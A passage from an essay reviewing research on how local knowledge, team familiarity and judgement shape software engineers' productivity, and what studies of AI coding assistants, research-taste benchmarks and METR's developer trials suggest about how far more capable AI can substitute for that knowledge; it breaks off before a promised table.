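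Records can sometimes supply tacit knowledge that would otherwise come from an experienced colleague, but a method that recovers this knowledge in one project may fail in another. Zhou and Mockus helped build a tool that learned from past reports to estimate whether someone had chosen the wrong product. It worked for Gnome, another open-source project, but not well for Mozilla.

### How long newcomers take

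In a 2010 study, Zhou and Mockus used project records to measure how many tasks developers completed each month as they spent longer on a project. The number levelled off within a few months in small and medium-sized projects, but took up to a year to do so in a large one. Newcomers tend to get easier work, however, and when Zhou and Mockus adjusted for task difficulty, productivity was still rising at the end of the three years the study covered.

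The developers also moved gradually towards more central tasks, those that mattered more to customers, the rest of the system and future work. Zhou and Mockus later summarised the result by saying that developers take three years to become fluent at central tasks in a big project. A manager who counted closed tasks would therefore think a newcomer was fully productive long before she was.

Three years may be too high an estimate of how long it takes to acquire local knowledge. Developers also gain general skill in that time, and the people who stay for three years may have been better from the start. A team also may not trust a newcomer with the payment code in her first month, even if she could handle it.

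In *Learning from Experience in Software Development*, Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa (2007) separate local from general experience. They analysed more than 14 years of records from a telecommunications firm, starting when the firm began developing a major product. The work came as modification requests, each for a particular change. For every request, they could see how much experience the developers had with the same system, related systems and unrelated ones.

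When one developer handled a request alone, experience with the same system raised productivity most. For requests that a group completed, and for whole releases of the system, varied experience in related systems mattered more. Experience in unrelated systems helped least in every case. A plausible reason is that larger changes affect several systems, so a group needs people who know the related ones.

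This ordering fits the weak link between total years and productivity, though it doesn't show how much the three kinds of experience differ in how strongly they are related to productivity. Selection may again play a part, because a firm may keep its best people on the system it cares about most. Records like these also can't show how much faster an able newcomer would learn, since companies rarely keep ability scores alongside them.

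### Knowing the team

Engineers also have to learn about their colleagues. The best evidence on this comes from Wipro, an Indian software services company whose project teams often formed and broke up. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, measured a team's familiarity as the average number of times each pair of members had worked together. A team of four has six pairs, so if those pairs have worked together 12 times in total, the team's familiarity is 2. Six more instances of a pair working together would raise it to 3, an increase of 50%.

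Huckman and Staats (2013), in *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, measured the effect across 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees. A 50% increase in familiarity over the previous three years went with 19% fewer defects and 30% smaller deviations from budget. Familiarity predicted performance better than the experience of individual members or the project manager did. Years at the firm had no consistent relationship with team performance, although years in a particular role did help.

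These figures concern quality and planning, and we can't convert them into hours saved. They may also overstate the benefit of familiarity, because managers have good reason to keep a successful team together and break up a failing one. The work was also fairly routine, and Huckman and Staats suspect that familiarity helps less with highly creative work and that people who stay together too long may become stale.

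Still, the result makes sense, because members of many teams don't know who has which information, and finding out takes time. An engineer who has worked with the veteran for two years knows to ask him about failed payments, which can save her a day of reading. A second Wipro study found that teams with more varied experience generally did worse, but that teams whose members had often worked together could benefit from the variety.

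*Unpacking Team Familiarity*, which covers three years of projects at a large Indian outsourcing firm, found that familiarity among teammates helped significantly more if they had gained it while working in the same place, perhaps because they overhear things that nobody would put in a message. Team stability seems to matter most when the system is hard to understand. In the Whitman School of Management's *How Should Companies Best Staff the Teams That Perform Software Maintenance* (2023), Michel Benaroch reports that changes in a team's membership reduce maintenance productivity when the system is very complex, and warns companies not to treat all systems alike.

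### Brooks's law

If local knowledge is slow to acquire, hiring more people can slow a project down. Frederick Brooks managed the development of the operating system OS/360 at IBM in the 1960s. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

Suppose six engineers have 72 engineer-weeks of work left, so they will finish in 12 weeks. Their manager adds four newcomers. For the first eight weeks, the newcomers produce nothing useful, and each takes up half of one veteran's time with questions. The team therefore does the work of four people and completes 32 engineer-weeks, leaving 40. After that, the newcomers work at half the veterans' speed, so the ten people do the work of eight and need five more weeks. The project takes 13 weeks, one more than it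 would have without the newcomers.

Whether the law holds depends on how much work remains. With 360 engineer-weeks left, the original six would need 60 weeks, and the enlarged team would finish in 49. It also depends on how fast the newcomers learn. If they needed only four weeks of training in the first example, the project would take 11 weeks, and hiring them would be worthwhile. Brighter newcomers might learn that quickly, and so might ordinary ones with better documentation. So general ability can be very valuable even on a project where nearly all the delay comes from missing local knowledge.

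The example leaves out the time needed to keep everyone informed after training. Six people form 15 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and ten people form 45. Managers tend to overlook this time. In experiments and real projects, Staats (2012) and his co-authors found that people underestimated completion times more as teams grew, partly because they thought too much about the extra workers and too little about coordination.

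### Learning a codebase that AI helped write

Engineers have traditionally learned much of what they know about a codebase by writing its code. If an AI assistant writes the code, they may finish sooner but know less about it.

Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested this in *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026) with 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Each person did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools they liked and one without AI. One task was to write a small program from scratch, and the other was to extend or fix an existing one. The order and which task allowed AI were random.

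After each task, an OpenAI model generated questions about the code the participant had just produced. Some were about where the program did a certain thing, and others were about how the code worked or why the participant had chosen a particular approach. The experimenters removed trivial and meaningless questions and graded the answers. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code, but could not use AI or search the web.

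With AI, the median participant completed 84% of the task, compared with 35% without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After adjusting for the task, the person's education and other factors, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that using AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 11). People who had used AI also seemed to take longer to answer, but that difference disappeared in stricter analyses.

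The loss was much larger where AI helped most. When the task was to write tests for a program that managed films, those who used AI completed a median of 100% of it, compared with 42.5% for the others, but answered an average of only 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 93%. Nearly all of these results come from just 12 master's students, each of whom did the task either with AI or without, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Undergraduates showed almost no loss, perhaps because their tasks left them few design choices to ask about.

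The AI users finished more than twice as much in the same 75 minutes, and the share of their program that they could explain was only 6 points lower, so they may well have understood more working code in total. But if a fault lies in the part of a program that an engineer can't explain, understanding the rest won't help her much.

Shen and Tamkin, two researchers working with Anthropic, found a larger loss when people had to learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 mostly junior developers who used Python regularly completed a short task with Trio, a Python library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant, and they finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%.

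Developers who asked the assistant for explanations scored better than those who had it write everything. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have scored better because they wanted to learn. It is therefore unclear whether a company could avoid the loss by telling its engineers to ask more questions.

One experiment tested knowledge of a library, which is general, and the programs in the other were at most about a thousand lines long. Neither tested what people knew months later about a large system that they had to keep running. The loss could grow over that time if each change built on code that nobody on the team had understood. It could also shrink, since engineers can ask an AI system to explain code that a departed colleague wrote. Neither experiment allowed people to do this while answering.

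AI assistants put some kinds of local knowledge at more risk than others. An engineer whose assistant repairs the billing system will still find out which customer relied on its odd rounding, because the customer will complain. She is less likely to learn which part of the code did the rounding, or what else depends on it, if she never had to work that out to make the repair.

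## Judgement about what to build

Even when an AI assistant writes the repair to the billing system, someone has to decide whether the repair is worth making. Engineers also need judgement to choose a problem, such as fixing the double charges or building annual subscriptions, and to choose an approach, such as patching the nightly job or replacing it. They need it to predict, before a release, what the change will break, and to decide when the work is finished.

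These decisions differ in how soon anyone finds out whether they were right. If an engineer predicts that a repair will break the odd rounding, she will probably know within days. The problems with a bad approach may take a year to appear, and by then so much else has changed that nobody can be sure of the cause. A company may never learn whether it chose the right problem, because it can't see what would have happened if it had built something else. Since people and AI systems both learn from feedback, good judgement should be easier to acquire where feedback is quick.

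### Ability, knowledge or something else

Suppose the veteran of the billing system moves to a company that makes software for insulin pumps. He will probably make worse decisions in his first week there than he did in his old job, because he doesn't know which faults are dangerous or what regulators will ask for. Releasing early and fixing problems later was often sensible with invoices, but with insulin it could kill someone. Much of his judgement was therefore knowledge rather than general ability, though some of that knowledge is general enough to be useful in the new job. For example, he has seen payments fail halfway, so he will ask what happens if the pump loses power in the middle of a dose.

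Suppose a brilliant graduate has to design a payments system. Her program asks a bank to charge a customer and gets no reply. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it doesn't, the customer may never pay. She could foresee this by reasoning alone, because it follows from the fact that messages sometimes get lost. But she can't deduce that customers may dispute a charge months later, or that accountants will want her to correct a mistake with a new entry instead of changing the old one. She could look up both in an afternoon if she thought to ask. Ability can replace experience when the consequences follow from what she already knows. Otherwise she needs the facts, or at least needs to know which questions to ask.

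In a third case, more knowledge makes judgement worse. A software architect with 25 years of experience insists on settling the whole design before anyone writes code. This was wise when a design mistake set her team back three months. If an AI agent can build three rough versions by the evening, it may be quicker to build all three and compare them. Her expertise has become routine rather than adaptive. She would do better if she remembered why she adopted the rule and noticed that the reason no longer applied. That takes knowledge and reasoning, but also a willingness to give up a method that has worked well for her.

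That kind of willingness is neither ability nor knowledge, and neither are values. Two engineers with the same facts and equal reasoning ability may still disagree about the odd rounding because one cares more about the large customer and the other about keeping the code simple. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says more generally that when several answers are reasonable, an expert's decision depends on their experience and values.

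The three cases suggest that judgement is mostly knowledge of consequences, which engineers extend to unfamiliar situations by reasoning. The rest is values and temperament. Calling one engineer's values better judgement than another's makes little sense until someone has said whose interests the software should serve.

### Expertise when an agent writes the code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of how people and AI systems share these decisions. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands on a user's instructions. Its researchers analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

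A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating applies to the task, not the person's career. A senior engineer asking her first question about Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if he can say exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and notices the month-end case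 it gets wrong.

Anthropic then compared sessions that had the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. A session counted as a verified success if the user appeared to have achieved the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. A session "hit trouble" if there was clear evidence that something went wrong, such as an error or repeated attempts.

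| How the session ended | Rated novice | Rated intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| At least partial success, after hitting trouble | 60% | 80% to 81% |
| Abandoned, after hitting trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. In other studies of programmers, the benefit of experience also levels off. A typical expert prompt also led to more work, with about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice prompt.

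Being a software professional mattered much less than expertise at the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. On the looser measure of success, the rates were 89% and 88%. Anthropic concludes that a coding background is becoming less relevant to successful programming, while understanding the problem still matters.

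That may be true, but the five-point gap is weak evidence for it. A lawyer who writes a script to find missing clauses in contracts is probably attempting something easier than an engineer who changes a payment system. Lawyers who use a coding agent at all may also be unusually able or technically minded.

The gap between novices and others is also hard to interpret, because asking Claude to verify its work counts as a sign of expertise in this study and also produces the passing tests that count as evidence of success. A novice who never asks for tests may have a working program but no tests to show that it works. This could be why novices do only about half as well as intermediate users on verified success but come much closer on partial success.

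The expertise rating may also reflect general ability. Anthropic intends it to measure something different, but bright people, like knowledgeable ones, can be expected to give precise instructions and choose checks well. Comparing the same person's sessions in familiar and unfamiliar fields would help separate general ability from expertise.

A more basic limit is that Anthropic could not observe what happened after a session. It judged success by the user's own goal, so someone who built a useless feature with passing tests would count as successful. The study therefore provides evidence about choosing an approach and checking the result, but hardly any about choosing the right problem.

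The 70% may also overstate how much of the planning came from the users' own judgement. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data. Each analysed a data set with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. Four decisions in the analysis each had two defensible answers, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case for that answer, and the analysts did not know it had been chosen at random.

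The analysts chose the answer the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. The trial shows that a person can make a decision without supplying much of the judgement behind it. It doesn't show that the analysts would have followed bad advice, because both answers were reasonable and deferring did little harm.

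### Research taste

AI companies are especially interested in a kind of judgement they call research taste. It is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results, and some definitions also include choosing which problems to study. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats taste as the main skill besides coding that AI systems would need to take over AI research.

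Taste matters so much in these forecasts because AI experiments use expensive computers. Even when AI systems can write the code for any experiment in minutes, a company has only enough computing power to run some of them. A researcher who picks more informative experiments will learn more from the same computers. *TastyBench*, which describes an early attempt to measure taste, therefore calls it a multiplier on computing power.

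Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate that the best researchers' taste would let them get about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher with the same resources. Lifland raised his estimate from 3.7 to 4, partly because of early results from a test of AI systems' taste. Halstead's estimate is 4.35.

Nobody has measured this ratio directly. The group says only some of the numbers in its model come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It also surveyed 12 people, but treats the results as very weak evidence.

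The estimate is at least plausible. "The best" here means roughly one researcher in a thousand. If taste varied as much as programmers' lasting speed on well-defined tasks does, a researcher at that level would be about 3.8 times as good as the median. This shows only that a factor of four would not be unusual, because the programming data are weak evidence about people so far from the median.

Pay differs far more than that. Epoch AI's *economics of superstar ai researchers* estimates that a few researchers earn over $30 million a year, perhaps more than a hundred times the pay of an average postdoctoral researcher in AI. A pay gap that large does not require an equally large gap in taste, and the paper calls the idea that these researchers are simply vastly better, perhaps because of their taste, the "naive explanation". If a company spends $1 billion on experiments, a researcher who makes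 them 5% more productive could be worth $50 million.

People also disagree about where taste comes from. The essay *Research is exploration* argues that people get it from experience of experiments, either their own or those they learn about from textbooks and other experts, and that it is not a generic capacity. On this view, thinking harder helps for a while, but the benefit then falls sharply until new results arrive. If that is right, a system that reasons better will not have much better taste until it has seen more experiments.

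### Can a model choose a better next step?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compared the company's models with its own researchers. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it recovered.

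Each model received only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, given the session's outcome, then judged whether that step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

The 64% comes only from cases where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, it does not mean that the model had better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both figures held for the same model, it would beat the researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions left room for improvement.

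Choosing cases by how they turned out also makes some good decisions look bad. A researcher who first checks the most likely cause of a crash and finds nothing wrong has taken a detour, but she may have been right to check because, unlike the judge, she didn't know the outcome.

The improvement between models is more informative, because every model was tested on the same 129 moments. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the 13-point rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

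### Later tests

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided the problem of hindsight by running the experiments that models and people proposed. Its eight AI research tasks cover areas such as selecting training data and training language models. The model or person being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used their best attempt on each task as the standard.

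They measured taste by comparing the computing time a model and the best expert needed to reach the same result. A model that took 20 hours where the expert took 40 would score 2. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

On tasks of this kind, the best models now choose experiments better than good specialists do. But the tasks gave fast, clear scores, which many real problems lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts were never tested without the scoring method.

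The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In software, the equivalent mistake would be to declare a bug fixed after a day without it, when it occurs only once a month.

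Among 540 of the models' final submissions, none contained a major component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this is not evidence of a human advantage.

*TasteVal* also gives some evidence on whether taste depends on reasoning. Opus 5.0 scored higher when it did more thinking, which suggests that reasoning can improve taste without more training. But in the setting with the most thinking, the model also searched the literature much more widely, so it may have gained knowledge too. Its score in that setting was 1.38 times its score in the next-highest one, a difference that could be due to chance.

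*TasteVal* gave everyone the problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing the choice of problem by asking models to compare 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had discussed each pair and had a confident preference. Other researchers would agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and guessing would give 50%. However, the test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which proposals would have produced better research.

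*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. Nineteen models proposed studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI models compared these proposals with summaries of highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, without knowing which was which. Graders preferred the designs of almost all the leading models released in 2026 to Snyder's, but they mostly did not think the models' questions were as valuable as his.

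Snyder's papers were a hard standard because Hall and Myers chose ones that had already proved influential. A deeper problem was that the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were good. The models may lack a sense of what matters in politics, or there may be no shared standard for them to meet.

A case from the natural sciences suggests that models sometimes lack knowledge of a field. The physicist Matthew Schwartz worked with Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Claude-shaped science* that these connections were often correct but unremarkable at first. He then worked with experts in those fields to steer the toolkit towards questions they cared about. Claude was in a similar position to the brilliant graduate with the payments system, who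 could reason well but did not know what to ask.

### Will judgement remain a human advantage?

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that people still had an advantage, "for now", in research taste and judgement, including choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. One argument that this advantage will last is that feedback on such judgements is slow and ambiguous. A company can train a model on millions of programs that either pass or fail their tests, but it can't do the same with decisions about which product to build.

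The opposing argument is that judgement is one more capability that improves as models get better. Anthropic notes that AI systems once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles but later became good at both. The *TasteVal* results support this view for choosing experiments, because scores closely tracked models' general capability. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet have trained for taste directly.

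The results for choosing problems are less clear. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests, did little better than guessing on the *TASTE* comparisons. This counts against the idea that higher general capability automatically brings better judgement. However, the test is small, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. They also found that Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs where the two proposals addressed different questions.

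Models have improved fast at decisions that have clear results which arrive quickly, and can now beat specialists at them, so people no longer have an advantage in all judgement. These decisions include predicting which tests a change will break and choosing between two designs that engineers can build and measure. Nobody has shown that models can beat specialists at deciding which product to build, but the evidence that people are better at it comes mainly from other people's opinions.

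Some forecasters expect even that to change soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think AI systems able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update relies heavily on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research, which does not directly test whether models choose good problems.

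Claude Code sessions may give an earlier sign in ordinary software work. Anthropic suggests that if expertise starts to matter less to whether sessions succeed, models are probably beginning to supply the judgement that users now bring. Even then, the measure of success would have to include whether the program was worth building, which Anthropic's current measure does not.

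## Whether the human evidence limits what more capable AI can add

If most differences between engineers come from what they have learned, a more intelligent AI system might help less with software than its test scores suggest. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Among engineers, output depends more on accumulated knowledge than on general ability.
2. The same holds for AI systems that do engineers' work.
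3. AI systems lack much of the knowledge that matters.
4. They cannot acquire it quickly.

If all four are true, greater general ability alone would speed up software work only modestly.

### Who defends the argument, and who rejects it

Few people defend all four premises in this form, but several well-known writers have defended parts of the argument. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a mind can do little without a suitable environment and culture. He wrote that people owe most of their abilities to the tools and knowledge of their civilisation, so a better brain alone would not achieve much more. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, the economist Robin Hanson similarly argued that a mind is powerful mainly because it contains many useful pieces of knowledge, and only secondarily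 because of its basic design.

Both wrote before language models had learned from much of the world's public code, so the claim that AI systems lack knowledge now has to be narrower. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers a narrower version in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He argues that employees are valuable more because they build up context, study their own failures and improve with practice than because of their raw intelligence. He compares training a model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils, where each pupil leaves after one mistake and the next gets only written notes about it. But he doesn't think the limit is permanent. He expects rapid progress once AI systems can learn on the job, because copies of a system could pool what they learn.

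In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that better minds can bring large gains. He points to human evolution, in which a brain a few times larger than a chimpanzee's led to vastly greater achievements. Chollet could reply that people achieved these things by accumulating knowledge over thousands of years. Both can be right, because chimpanzees do not learn engineering even when raised among people. The larger brain made it possible to accumulate the knowledge, so this is another case of mediation, in which ability has its effect through knowledge.

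### From engineers to AI systems

The evidence on engineers supports the first premise only in a limited sense. Employers select engineers for ability, which narrows the range of ability among them, and ability raises output partly by helping engineers learn faster. For both reasons, we can't infer what a large increase in ability would do from a small difference in output between more and less able colleagues.

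One could extrapolate the human pattern beyond the human range. An engineer at the 90th percentile of ability probably produces about 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as the median. If output kept rising by the same proportion with each standard deviation of ability, an engineer five standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in 3.5 million reaches, would produce about 1.9 to 2.8 times the median. But nobody has studied enough engineers at that level to know whether the pattern holds. The gains might shrink at higher levels of ability, because reasoning alone can't reveal what is in a customer's spreadsheet, or grow, if a sufficiently able system could solve problems that nobody can solve now.

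AI systems can also work faster than engineers and run in many copies, differences that the human studies could not examine. An engineer who reads 1,000 lines of code an hour would need 1,100 hours, more than half a working year, to read a codebase of 1.1 million lines. A hundred copies of an AI system that each read ten times as fast would need about an hour. The copies would still have to combine what they found, and engineers learn a codebase by changing it as well as by reading it. But an AI system no more intelligent than the engineer could still gain some local knowledge far sooner.

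Psychologists can estimate the effect of general ability alone by comparing, at least statistically, engineers who know the same amount but differ in ability. But a new AI model has usually learned more facts than its predecessor, reasons better and has had more practice using programming tools, all from the same training. So even if better reasoning alone would help little, the next model could still help a lot.

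This objection does not apply to a private company's local knowledge, which models cannot learn from public data. The argument is therefore stronger for local knowledge than for general programming knowledge, which models already have plenty of.

### METR's first trial

The best-known evidence that local knowledge limits AI comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025, its researchers tested whether AI tools helped developers who already knew their code extremely well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They recruited 16 regular contributors to open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. On average, these developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it.

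The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features. Each task took about two hours. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they didn't have to use AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a time saving of 39% on average, and machine-learning experts 38%.

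Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons and found evidence for five of them. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which would explain why they kept using it. The tools were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions in Cursor. The projects were large and complex. The other two reasons concern knowledge. The developers knew their projects very well, and the AI tools lacked unwritten knowledge that the developers had.

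The evidence for these two reasons is moderate. For about half the tasks, developers had rated in advance how familiar they were with that type of task and whether they could do it from memory. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks and on tasks they could do from memory. One developer said that AI behaved like a new contributor and did not pick the right place to make a change. Another said that the model did not know that a particular line had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility", which is very similar to what the veteran knew about the odd rounding.

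These developers thought AI had made them faster, so they weren't making excuses for a slowdown. But the researchers sometimes asked leading questions. Familiarity with a type of task also includes general skill, such as that gained from writing many similar tests in other projects. Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of these comparisons, because each used only part of an already small data set.

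Even if AI reliably slowed developers more on familiar tasks, that would not prove that the tools did worse on those tasks. Suppose a task takes any developer 80 minutes with AI. A developer who would need 100 minutes without AI saves 20 minutes, while an expert who would need 60 loses 20. The tool performs identically in both cases, and only the developers' knowledge differs. The trial is therefore better evidence that local knowledge speeds people up than that AI is slow because it lacks that knowledge.

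The results come from tools that are now almost two years old. Becker and colleagues said that more reliable systems could speed up the same developers on the same projects, and they expected smaller, newer projects to benefit more from AI.

### The second trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

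| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. But the change from the first trial to the returning developers' result is larger than chance would usually produce, if we treat the two estimates as independent. These developers still had years of local knowledge that a model lacked. If AI went from slowing them down to speeding them up, better tools overcame much of that disadvantage in less than a year, though some of the improvement may have come from the developers' additional practice with AI.

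The new developers' result also counts against the view that local knowledge was the main obstacle. Their projects were more varied and included smaller, newer and less mature ones, where local knowledge should matter less. On that view, AI should have helped them more than it helped the returning developers, but the estimated benefit is smaller. The intervals overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence.

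The larger problem is that METR's trial probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some developers refused to take part, partly because METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150. Some participants found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that AI had probably sped developers up more than its estimates indicated, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much.

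A reanalysis shows how hard it is to correct for this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% reduction in time across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. TFD got an overall reduction of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that they resembled those with the largest gains.

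But that calculation cannot recover gains larger than any in the sample. Suppose a developer submits ten two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 6%, and holds back one that would take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. Across all eleven tasks, AI would cut the time from 40 hours to 20.8, a saving of 48% rather than 6%. It would also matter whether she would have done the long task without AI.

### Newer measurements

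Both trials are now out of date because developers in late 2026 use much more capable models. The newer evidence suggests larger gains, but it comes from different kinds of measurement.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent said that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. The speedup can exceed the increase in value because AI makes some minor tasks quick enough to be worth doing. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that isn't important to the project.

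These answers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

A later experiment did not rely on self-reports or need participants who would work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

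This is direct evidence that a more capable model can greatly increase what people get done, without anyone first teaching it a company's local knowledge. But it comes from a pilot with one task, which may have been unusually favourable because participants could measure the program's speed themselves and didn't need a veteran to tell them whether a change had helped.

The same limit applies to the evidence from inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, much of which Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed of improvement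 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

Anthropic is a large organisation with plenty of local knowledge, so a doubling there would be unexpected if the need for such knowledge severely limited what AI could add. But its staff can supply that knowledge while the models do the rest of the work. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, was "a substantial step" beyond an earlier model, but specifically on tasks whose results can be verified.

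Models do less well on some work that a particular employer needs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from her own organisation, the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index of general capability. High general capability therefore wasn't enough for those tasks, but the test doesn't show whether the models needed more local knowledge, better judgement or greater reliability.

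### Giving agents the missing knowledge

A direct way to test whether AI lacks knowledge is to supply knowledge without changing the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SkillsBench* with "skills", which are folders of instructions that may include example files or small programs. A skill might explain how to read a certain file format or which checks to run on a security log. Each skill covers a class of problems and must not contain the answer to the task at hand.

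Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 tasks in eight fields. Agents passed an average of 33.9% of the tasks without skills and 50.5% with them. The pass rate rose less on the 16 software engineering tasks, from 37.6% to 49.2%, than on the natural science tasks, where it rose from 42.0% to 70.8%. They suggest that skills help most in fields that models' training covers poorly. If so, general programming knowledge is among the smallest gaps in what models know.

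The same data can be used to compare adding knowledge with switching to a stronger model. All the models in this table used the same agent software, OpenHands.

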